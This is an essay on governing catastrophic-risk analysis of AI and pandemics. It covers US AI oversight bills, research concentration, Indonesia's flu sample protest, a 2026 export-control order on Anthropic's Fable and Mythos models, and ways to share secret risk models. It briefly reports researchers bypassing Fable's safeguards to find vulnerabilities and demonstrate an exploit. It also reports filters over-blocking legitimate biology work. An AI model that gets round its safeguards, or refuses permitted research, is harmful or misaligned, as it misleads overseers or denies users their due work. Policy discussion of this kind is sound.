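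On 23 July the two sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that going from draft to bill took only seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules would soon be outdated and that accountable independent verifiers would work better.

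These provisions mostly concern what companies disclose. A developer might explain how it tests whether a model can help with biological weapons without revealing what the government found when it tested the same model. If the company's findings differed from the government's, the public would see only the company's.

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and Congress had two more proposals to consider. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer reported that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model comes out. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

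Any of these would give the government's tests a basis in law, which CAISI lacked when officials told it to stop publishing. But a regulator could still evaluate a model, block it and keep the reasons secret. To let outsiders check its decisions, a law would have to require it to publish its procedure and at least a summary of each result, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so if it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

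## Who is shut out of catastrophic-risk analysis, and what follows?

A law requiring the US government to publish its AI test results would mostly help people who already have powerful models, fast computers and money. Most of the world's researchers have little access to any of these, and many are also excluded because of their citizenship. They could read a published result but might not be able to repeat it or produce a competing one.

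### What an open licence leaves out

An open licence gives everyone legal permission to use, copy and change a model or dataset. The owner can no longer refuse permission, but other barriers remain.

| Barrier | Who it keeps out | What an open licence changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance and citizenship | Almost all foreigners, and most citizens | Nothing, because the material stays secret |
| Access to frontier models | People the developer or a government has not approved | Nothing, unless the developer releases the model itself |
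| Computing power | Groups that cannot buy or rent enough of it | Nothing |
| Data | People without intelligence, company or patient records | Frees only the data that the owner may lawfully release |
| Money | Researchers without grants or salaries for this work | Removes the licence fee |
| Training | People who cannot run or judge the model | Lets them study real code, though somebody may still have to teach them |

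The United States ordinarily grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so even a leading foreign epidemiologist usually can't review a classified American assessment.

Computing power can limit who is able to use even a free program. Researchers testing the inputs of CovidSim, the British pandemic model, ran it 6,000 times. If each run took an hour, a group with one computer would need 250 days, while a group with a hundred computers would need two and a half days.

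Every test of a frontier model costs money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, each using 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. One run costs $2,400. Ten runs, to measure how much the score varies by chance, cost $24,000, which is more than a lecturer earns in a year in many countries.

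A health ministry that downloads an open pandemic model also needs data on its own country's households and hospitals. If nobody has collected that data, its analysts may have to use figures from a richer country, and they need enough training to notice when those figures don't fit local conditions. A grant could pay for data collection and training, but funders often want to see earlier results, which are hard to produce without data or staff.

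### Who does the research?

The best evidence on who publishes in this field comes from *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). It found 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". It reviewed the 1,105 that remained after excluding irrelevant and unconnected documents.

Authors in the United States and Britain, which have about 5 per cent of the world's people, contributed around 60 per cent of the publications. That is nearly 30 times as many per head as in the rest of the world. Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed substantially. Only a few authors worked outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

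About 75 per cent of the authors were men, judging by their first names, and so were all ten of the most prolific. The field has grown from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but many of the most prolific authors work at a few institutions. These include the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was another until it closed. Jehn and colleagues argue that this concentration makes it hard for researchers outside the United States and Britain to enter the field.

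The study probably understates how many people work on these dangers elsewhere. It would exclude a Brazilian paper on global crop failure that never uses either English phrase, as well as any government's secret assessment. The literature on nuclear war did not even form its own group. The figures show that the people who use the field's central terms are far from representative of humanity, but they do not prove that the field is unusually closed, because much of science is also concentrated in rich countries.

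The money has also come from a small group of donors. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists some of the main sources. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. It had also given the Future of Humanity Institute more than $14 million. The list is incomplete and now five years old, but it shows how much a few donors could influence which questions researchers had time to study.

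### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes when they first posted their paper in 2021, argue that a narrow group has built its own values into the field's definitions and priorities. They call the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach". Its supporters judge outcomes by total well-being and believe that the far future may matter more than the needs of people alive now. They hope that technology will give rise to beings who live better lives than humans do.

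Such values enter, for example, through Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technical progress therefore falls into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange, though they acknowledge that researchers need to survey the public far more widely.

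Later definitions refer to the loss of humanity's "potential" instead. Applying them requires a value judgment, because an analyst has to decide what that potential is before deciding what threatens it. Two people could agree on every fact about a stagnant but peaceful world and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

Values can affect priorities even more. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10 million billion people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. If all those people count equally, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10 billion lives on average. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, it saves 8,000. A vaccination campaign certain to save 100,000 lives would therefore rank below the project under the first assumption and above it under the second, even though the estimate of risk is the same.

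Cremer and Kemp also connect these priorities to secrecy. Once people see a danger as a threat to national survival, they may accept emergency powers and leave decisions to military and intelligence officials. Fear of nuclear war helped justify unprecedented secrecy in the United States and gave the president alone the power to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to debate policies before governments adopt them.

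### Replies to the critique

One reply is that people with very different values still have reason to prevent extinction. *Existential risk as common cause* makes this case for a long list of values, from security to tradition. It also points out that agreeing extinction is bad is not enough to make preventing it the top priority. Extinction must also be fairly likely and fairly soon, and people must be able to do something about it.

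This answers only part of the critique, because Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree that extinction is bad. They object mainly to definitions that go beyond extinction. They want researchers to study the chance of extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good.

Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) also drew replies on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. One commenter complained that the paper tried to cover too much and asserted many points without engaging with the best counterarguments. For example, the paper questioned whether speeding up safer technologies and slowing down riskier ones was more feasible than banning the dangerous ones, but did not present the case that it was. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to identify unanswered questions,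 not settle them.

The same commenter pointed out that people who have not been born can't vote. A majority of today's voters might reject a policy that would slightly inconvenience them and prevent a disaster in 2150, even though the people at risk would support it. This is a serious problem for any purely democratic solution. But nobody elected philosophers to represent future people, and philosophers disagree about what those people would want.

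Another commenter objected to the paper's suggestion that a long future without industry might be acceptable to people who value freedom or equality. The commenter wrote that nearly half of children would die in such a world. Someone who values equality could reasonably see that as a catastrophe without being a techno-utopian.

Researchers have since moved partly in the direction Cremer and Kemp wanted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes defining existential risk primarily as the risk of human extinction, much as US law does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* keeps the broader definition but treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, so a reader who cares only about extinction can ignore the other two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* still defines existential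 risk by the loss of "long-term potential".

The critique is strongest on definitions, because anyone can read a definition and see the values in it. It offers less evidence that a more representative group would estimate risks more accurately. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work on diverse groups and encouraging results from citizens' assemblies, but no case of such a group estimating a catastrophic risk more accurately.

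Fear of offending funders may also shut critics out. Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because of this fear. Several funders replied publicly that they would not punish such criticism, and one said that whoever had made the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Although there is no proof that any funder would have retaliated, the fear Cremer described could by itself keep useful criticism out of print.

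### Why Indonesia stopped sharing flu viruses

In early 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries had long shared flu samples without payment. The laboratories used them to track how the virus was changing and to prepare strains for vaccines, which companies then made and sold.

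Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had supplied the virus but had no guarantee of getting the vaccine in a pandemic, when rich countries would probably buy most of the supply.

By withholding samples, Indonesia made it harder for anyone to notice a dangerous mutation, including people who could have warned Indonesians. But the protest also gave the country bargaining power it had lacked while it shared samples freely. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires vaccine makers that receive samples through the WHO's network to sign contracts to share benefits, for example by donating part of their pandemic vaccine production or reserving it at affordable prices.

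The 2011 framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it did not apply to Covid-19. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement. Under its planned system for sharing pathogens and benefits, countries would quickly provide samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. This share would include a donation of at least 10 per cent of production.

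If those manufacturers made a billion doses in the first few months, the WHO would get 200 million, at least half of them free. The poorer half of humanity would still have to compete for the other 800 million, but it would have a firmer claim than Indonesia had in 2007.

The members left the detailed rules to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Negotiators have disagreed about how firmly to bind companies and whether people should have to accept conditions before downloading genetic sequences. Such conditions might secure more vaccines for poorer countries, but they could also delay a scientist who needs a sequence on the first day of an outbreak.

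### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the programme had begun in April with about 50 partners and was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

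Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

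Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

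If that is right, the order withheld little that attackers could not get elsewhere. But most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its product. The government did not publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for a set of US organisations, while foreign partners had to wait. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

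For nearly three weeks, outside researchers in Berlin or Boston could not start or repeat a test on either model. They could still use Anthropic's weaker models, but those results might not apply to the strongest ones. The number of studies the order interrupted is unknown, and a short delay may have done little lasting damage. The larger change was that foreign researchers who depend on American models now know they can lose access in an evening.

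The restored Fable also had a stricter filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos by application

Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. Anyone who can pay may use Fable 5.2, released in November, but its safeguards limit work on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

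At the June release, Anthropic expected Fable's filters to trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The average can be low even if the filters heavily affect a small group. Suppose virologists account for 2 per cent of sessions, and the filters stop 90 per cent of theirs but only 3 per cent of everyone else's. The average is still below 5 per cent, but virologists can hardly use the model for their work.

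The actual rates for different professions are not public, but Anthropic concluded that its biology filters were too strict. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology that people could use for good or harm. Many researchers who study engineered pandemics work in those areas.

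The safeguards also limit what an outsider can measure. A test of Fable shows what an ordinary user can get from it, but somebody who stole the model or found a general way around its safeguards would have access to capabilities closer to those of Mythos. A researcher therefore needs Mythos, which is harder to obtain, to estimate the worst case.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports scores of 89.6 per cent on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 76.3 per cent on another cybersecurity test. Outsiders who have access only to Fable can read these scores but can't reproduce them. They also can't safely compare the second score with those of other companies, because each developer's result comes from different tasks.

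An approved laboratory can do more with Mythos than it could with Fable. But the programmes are for organisations, so someone like titotal, who found the faults in the *AI 2027* forecast in their spare time, might not qualify. A political scientist studying how governments respond to AI risk might not fit either programme. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which could deter a group with confidential records.

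### What exclusion costs

The best-documented harm of shutting outsiders out of catastrophic-risk analysis is that they can't check it for errors. When a committee finally examined the US bioterrorism assessment, it found a wrong formula that the project's own staff had missed. But nobody has shown that people from the countries now left out would have found more errors.

Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same faults, and committee members who have read the same papers tend to be misled in the same way. A reviewer from a different country or profession is therefore useful if that person tends to make different mistakes.

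Distrust has also done demonstrable harm. Indonesia stopped cooperating because it suspected that others would profit from its samples while its own people went without vaccines. The secrecy around AI is less certain to have a similar effect. A government that could lose access to American models overnight has a reason to prefer Chinese ones or build its own, and it may also be less willing to report accidents to Washington. But it might do both anyway for commercial or military reasons.

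The claim that exclusion leaves people unwarned rests mostly on argument, not on documented cases. Secret assessments may well contain warnings that would help a foreign health ministry, but proving the claim would require finding a warning that officials withheld and a disaster it could have reduced. Secrecy makes such cases hard to find. The US government's framework for testing AI models adds to the uncertainty because it is unreleased, so outsiders do not know whom officials would warn about a dangerous result.

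The claim that analysts in rich countries give advice that fails elsewhere rests largely on argument, but a simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each infected person passes a virus to three others. If people in a rich country cut their contacts by 70 per cent, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. In a crowded city where most people must leave home to earn money, they might manage only 50 per cent. Each case then leads to 1.5 new ones, and the outbreak keeps growing. A model built with data from the rich country would recommend a policy that imposes hardship on the city without stopping the disease.

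### When exclusion protects people

Narrow access can also help the people it excludes. If publishing the recipe for a pathogen led to an attack, countries with few hospitals and no vaccine factories might suffer most. A doctor in Malawi is safer if secrecy keeps the recipe from terrorists, even though it also keeps the recipe from her. Giving every government the recipe would also create more places from which it could leak.

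The same reasoning supports giving Mythos to defenders first. If one of Anthropic's partners finds a flaw in a widely used program and its maker repairs it, a school in Peru can install the update without having access to Mythos. About 200 organisations could protect a very large number of people this way, provided they repair the software those people use. But software that is common in poor countries and earns little money may get less attention, and the people who rely on it had no say in choosing the partners.

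Vaccines are harder to share than software updates. Once a company has fixed a program, it can copy the fix for almost nothing, so the first country to get it loses nothing when others get it too. A vaccine dose given in Sydney can't also protect somebody in Jakarta. When protection is scarce, people outside need both a promise of a share and confidence that those inside mean well, and Indonesia had no such promise in 2007.

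## How can access be shared without publishing everything?

Under the agreement that followed Indonesia's protest, vaccine makers received virus samples under certain conditions. Risk analysts can similarly share part of their work with some people on stated terms. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes access to data as a continuum from the public domain to highly classified material, with several options in between. These options differ in what outsiders can check and in how they fail.

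### Sharing the structure widely and the numbers narrowly

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same analysis. At Jackson and colleagues' workshop, experts supported it for AI risk models. They would share general findings widely but keep detailed scenarios, parameters and some parts of the models' structure for trusted technical bodies. How much each body received could depend on its security clearance and legal duties.

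Participants thought a model's structure is often more useful to others than its parameters, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. A bank in Kenya could combine the three steps of the invented cyberattack with its own figures, whereas a probability estimated for American companies might mislead it. Someone who has only the structure can look for a missing step or a correlation the analyst ignored, but can't judge whether the secret numbers are credible.

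The detailed version may leak. If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 18 per cent with 20 readers and 87 per cent with 200. Participants also suggested sharing a different threat model with each audience. That could let a company show its regulator a reassuring model and its insurer an alarming one without either finding out, so at least one independent reader should see all the versions.

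### Standing panels of cleared reviewers

A permanent panel could work faster than the committee that spent two years on the US bioterrorism assessment, because its members would already have clearances and know the previous edition. They would read the whole model and publish a judgement of the method without revealing the secret inputs. For example, they could report that the equations were correct but the ranges too narrow.

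The US government has long used a group called JASON, mostly academic scientists with clearances, for similar work. In 2006 JASON reviewed classified research on how the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons age. Its public summary concluded that most types would last at least a century. Members of Congress could use that conclusion when they debated new warheads, though people without clearance couldn't check the evidence behind it. In 2019 the Pentagon office that held JASON's main contract declined to renew it, and the group had to find another sponsor. A panel has a reason to soften its criticism when the agency it reviews also funds it.

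Workshop participants argued that no organisation should both help build a risk model and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggested assigning evaluators at random. If agencies choose their own evaluators, lenient evaluators will get more work.

A panel could also publish some evidence of its own competence by agreeing to a test with planted errors, like the one SaferAI gave its reviewer. Suppose an auditor plants ten errors in a secret model, and the panel finds eight of them along with four real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the panel has caught about 80 per cent of them, so the model probably had five real errors, of which one remains. The public could see those figures without seeing the model. But planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, especially when the real error is a mistaken assumption that the whole panel shares.

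### The protein data held in Geneva

One of the most developed examples of controlled release involves the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software no longer reliably recognised them, and they developed patches with four suppliers (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially with its partners for ten months and delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the patches.

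The journal *Science* published the paper. *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025) explains that the journal normally requires authors to make all their data and code public but allows exceptions for security. Here, the authors published their findings and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

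Researchers applying to IBBIS state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert biosecurity committee reviews each request. Microsoft describes several tiers of material, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software. Successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can release material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the programme permanently.

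An approved researcher can rerun or extend the study. If they find a mistake, however, the non-disclosure terms might prevent them from publishing the evidence for it.

The restricted material has already supported a second study. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a buyer could escape detection by ordering a redesigned gene in pieces. The team cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four patched tools robustly detected fragments as short as 50 DNA letters, and newer versions of the other two improved on the originals. But largely the same team ran both studies, so the second is weak evidence of whether a stranger with a good reason would get the data.

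IBBIS is also not entirely independent of the research. One of its staff co-wrote both papers, and Microsoft, which led the project, endowed the programme. Microsoft's description mentions no appeals process, so a scientist who was refused access to challenge the study would have no obvious next step.

The life scientist Alfonso Valencia made a different objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025). He saw the need to withhold the software as further evidence that this type of screening is weak. A defence that works only while attackers cannot study it may not last, and Wittmann and colleagues expect current tools to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Still, a patch that lasts a few years gives researchers time to develop something better.

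Controlled release also has to reach enough defenders. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi note in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the most commonly studied weaknesses tend to affect many screening tools at once. Their consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements and is setting up a standing group so that toolmakers can learn about a new weakness at the same time.

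### When safety is an excuse

Restrictions can also serve the owner's interests. In 2001 *Science* published a human genome paper by the company Celera without requiring it to put the data in the usual public database. According to Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, academic researchers could take only one megabase (a million DNA letters) of the genome's roughly 3,000 at a time without further permission. Brickley's *A Scrap over Sequences, Take Two* reports that a year later the journal made a special arrangement for the company Syngenta's rice genome, and 19 leading scientists signed a protest letter.

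Those companies were protecting commercial data. In 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of biological molecules, without the system's code. The ASBMB opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* reports that the journal's editor appeared to give biosecurity as a reason. Its author could not see how anyone could verify the research. DeepMind released the code for academic use later that year. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) wanted funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage people from using biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods.

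One way to test an owner's motives for restricting material is to propose that a neutral body hold it. A company worried only about terrorists should be willing to let an outside body approve its competitors' scientists. Access can also be partial. Under the policy for *BioDisclose*, a set of tests for dangerous biomedical answers from AI models, auditors may get only the smallest part of the restricted material that their research needs (*BioDisclose* (2026)).

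### Structured access and safe harbours

Seger and colleagues recommended structured access for researchers and auditors as an alternative to releasing very capable AI models openly. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets approved people use it there, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version. If someone misuses the model, the developer can end their access.

Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences*, organisations must describe themselves and their proposed work, and the company decides whether they qualify. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access to these tools and points out that managing access also makes it possible to oversee how people use them. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes copying the identity checks that banks use against money laundering.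 It argues that filtering requests works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do.

An approved researcher can repeat a developer's tests and try new ones. If a company reports that its model fails at a hacking task nine times in ten, the researcher can run the task 100 times to check. But the developer may be able to read the researcher's questions, change the model after the test, or turn away its harshest critics. It could deal with the problem of later changes by keeping the tested version available for a fixed period.

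Controlled access may still let in dishonest users. *BioTIER*, a set of tests for whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends giving verified scientists access to some material that the models should refuse to give others. It also notes that people share passwords or fake credentials, that institutions supervise staff unevenly, and that intent is harder to verify than identity (*BioTIER* (2026)).

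One developer's caution may also achieve little if a competitor is careless. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They add that nobody outside the companies can verify whether they follow their own safety frameworks, or whether the frameworks work.

Researchers who try to bypass a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their accounts or be sued. A legal safe harbour protects people from such penalties if they follow stated rules, such as telling the developer first and waiting a set time before publishing. Workshop participants wanted similar protection for developers, evaluators and governments that disclose a risk before anyone has a remedy. Without it, all three may have strong reasons to keep quiet.

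The participants also cited a long-running example from aviation. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A safe harbour for AI would need similar limits. A company that reports a serious fault after knowing about it for a year should still be responsible for the damage the fault caused.

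### Checking data without taking it away

In a secure enclave, researchers work on data inside a controlled computer system but cannot download it. The SOMAR archive uses one for data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Applicants must supply an ethics review, a signed data-use agreement and their CVs, according to SOMAR's *Data Access Application Guide*.

OpenSAFELY, a British system, lets researchers analyse patient records without seeing them. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the output before releasing it. Early in the pandemic, researchers used the system to study which of 17 million adults were most likely to die of Covid-19.

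A reviewer could check a secret risk model without seeing the government's incident records, by running the analysis on them and comparing the result with the published one. They could also change an assumption and run it again. But they would struggle to notice if somebody had entered half the records wrongly.

Answers to individually harmless questions can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a reviewer asks for the average fuel reserve at ten power stations and gets 12 hours, then asks for the average without station X and gets 13. The totals are 120 hours for ten stations and 117 for nine, so station X has three hours of fuel. The enclave's operators can prevent this by limiting questions about small groups or adding random errors to the answers, but both measures make honest checks less precise.

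Cryptography can sometimes let two parties use each other's information without seeing it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free system that scrambles a customer's DNA order and compares it with a scrambled list of hazards, so the supplier does not have to reveal the order and the system does not reveal the list. Its developers tried it on 67 million DNA letters from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. Matching is a fairly simple calculation, however, and running a large pandemic simulation on scrambled data would be far slower.

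### Proving that nobody changed the estimate

An agency can also prove that it has not altered a secret forecast. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters (64 for one common function). The same file always produces the same string, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. The agency publishes the string today and the file in, say, five years. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that the strings match.

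The agency must add a long random number to the file before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, if the file contains only a percentage between 0 and 100, to one decimal place, an outsider could calculate the fingerprints of all 1,001 possibilities in under a second and find the match. The random number makes guessing impractical.

If Imperial College London had published a fingerprint of its original pandemic code in March 2020, critics could have confirmed later that the outside team had tested the version behind Report 9.

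A fingerprint doesn't show whether a forecast is good. An agency could also cheat by publishing fingerprints of three forecasts (1, 10 and 50 per cent) and later revealing only the one that looked best. To prevent this, it should list every fingerprint in a public register, with the question and the date it will open the file. If a file stays closed after that date, everyone can see that the agency has broken its promise.

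### Secrecy with an expiry date

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Companies took an average of about 80 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2018 and 52 days in 2021. The deadline may have helped, though companies may also have sped up for other reasons.

A fixed deadline for publication suits software, but if the remedy were a vaccine that took five years, publishing after 90 days would mainly help attackers. Secrecy can instead end after a specified event, such as when most users have installed a fix. The US executive order on classification already lets officials choose either a date or an event for declassification.

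Expiry also gives analysts a reason to be careful. If their assumptions become public after three years, they will probably still be working when others find the mistakes, but after 25 years they may have retired.

The main danger for outsiders is that officials keep extending the secrecy. A better rule would release the material automatically unless a body outside the agency approved an extension, and would make the length of each extension public. That body would still have to approve some extensions, since new techniques can make old information more dangerous.

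### A neutral body that compares models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published work, including results from many independently built climate models, and gives governments a combined view. It does no research of its own. Workshop participants liked the idea of a similar body for AI risk.

A body of this kind can find conclusions that hold even when estimates differ, for example if three models produced estimates of $10 million, $40 million and $200 million for the yearly loss from AI-aided attacks.

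| Model | Yearly loss | Saved by faster software updates | Saved by staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| B | $40 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| C | $200 million | $100 million | $40 million |

If updates and training cost the same, updates rank above training in all three models. But if updates cost $20 million a year, they are worth buying only if model C is right, so the shared ranking is not enough to decide whether to spend the money.

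Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of catastrophes have no track record, so the body would have to choose the weights by judgement. It would also have to check that the models were independent. If all three groups had used the same language model to simulate the experts, their agreement would be weak evidence.

Jackson and colleagues also describe the IPCC's weaknesses. It works by consensus, which lets governments press for cautious wording, and it has historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of the models' projections. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to play down risks. A smaller body might resist their pressure better, but it could struggle to win trust or get the information it needed.

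The closest equivalent for AI is probably the International AI Safety Report. Özcan and colleagues note that Britain coordinated the first edition, published in January 2025, with experts from 30 countries. The report reviews research but does not involve competing groups running their risk models on the same inputs.

### Who chooses the gatekeeper?

Most of these arrangements depend on someone who can refuse access. A government agency may not want outsiders to find its mistakes, and an AI company may not want a critic to test its model. An independent nonprofit has fewer reasons to refuse, but it needs money. An endowment like the one for IBBIS helps because the donor cannot threaten to withhold next year's grant.

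Dividing the choice of gatekeepers would be safer. The owner of the material could appoint one member of a committee, a scientific academy another and the people at risk a third, all for fixed terms. If several committees hold the same material, they should tell each other about refusals. Otherwise an applicant can keep applying until one agrees, and the most lenient committee effectively decides, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

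Even a good committee will refuse far more honest people than terrorists. Suppose 1,000 people apply for access and one is a terrorist. If the committee has a 90 per cent chance of spotting the terrorist and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of everyone else, it will turn away about 50 honest applicants and at most one terrorist. Those refusals may be justified if one mistake could cause a pandemic, but they are a strong reason to offer a fair appeal.

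Applicants should get a decision, with reasons, by a deadline, and someone other than the original reviewers should hear any appeal. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted terms or sequences with its biological AI tools, says reviews may take up to 30 days. That wait might be acceptable for a long project but not during an outbreak. An appeal committee could offer a compromise, such as letting the applicant use an enclave instead of receiving the files.

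Sometimes the reasons for refusing access are secret. British courts face the same problem in some national security cases and use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person. The advocates generally cannot discuss that evidence with the person they represent, so they may miss an innocent explanation. A research gatekeeper could appoint similar advocates for refused applicants, with the same drawback.

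Publishing decisions about access would help outsiders spot unfairness. All of Us, an American health research programme, makes its users' project descriptions public and searchable so that others can audit them, according to its *Data Access Framework*. A gatekeeper could also publish the number of refusals by country and profession. It would then have to explain why it refused, for example, 60 per cent of Nigerian applicants but only 5 per cent of American ones.

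### A release plan for one model

Suppose an agency builds a model of ransomware attacks on hospitals, using the figures from the invented attack chain. Criminals make ten attempts a year, the three steps have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and each successful attack costs $50 million. AI raises the second probability to 0.6 because it can exploit an unpatched flaw in a widely used server program. The manufacturer needs three months to produce a patch, and hospitals need another six to install it.

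| Component | Who sees what at first | What happens later | Who might appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Everyone | No change | Anyone who finds it too vague |
| Structure | Everyone sees the three steps; approved reviewers also see how the flaw fits in | Everyone sees the full version once 90 per cent of hospitals have installed the repair | Researchers who suspect a missing step |
| Parameters | Everyone sees the figures without AI; reviewers also see 0.6 and the reason for it | Public at the same time as the full structure | Refused applicants, or hospitals that need more time |
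| Data | Everyone sees summary tables; reviewers run code on the incident records in an enclave | Records that identify a hospital stay closed | Refused applicants, or hospitals whose records are included |
| Code | Everyone gets the calculator; reviewers also get the program that simulates the flaw | The agency publishes the simulation after the repair, unless it would help with other attacks | Refused applicants, or the manufacturer |
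| Results | Everyone sees a range of $25 million to $40 million a year and a fingerprint of the exact figure | The agency reveals the exact figure with the parameters | Anyone who thinks the range is too wide to use |

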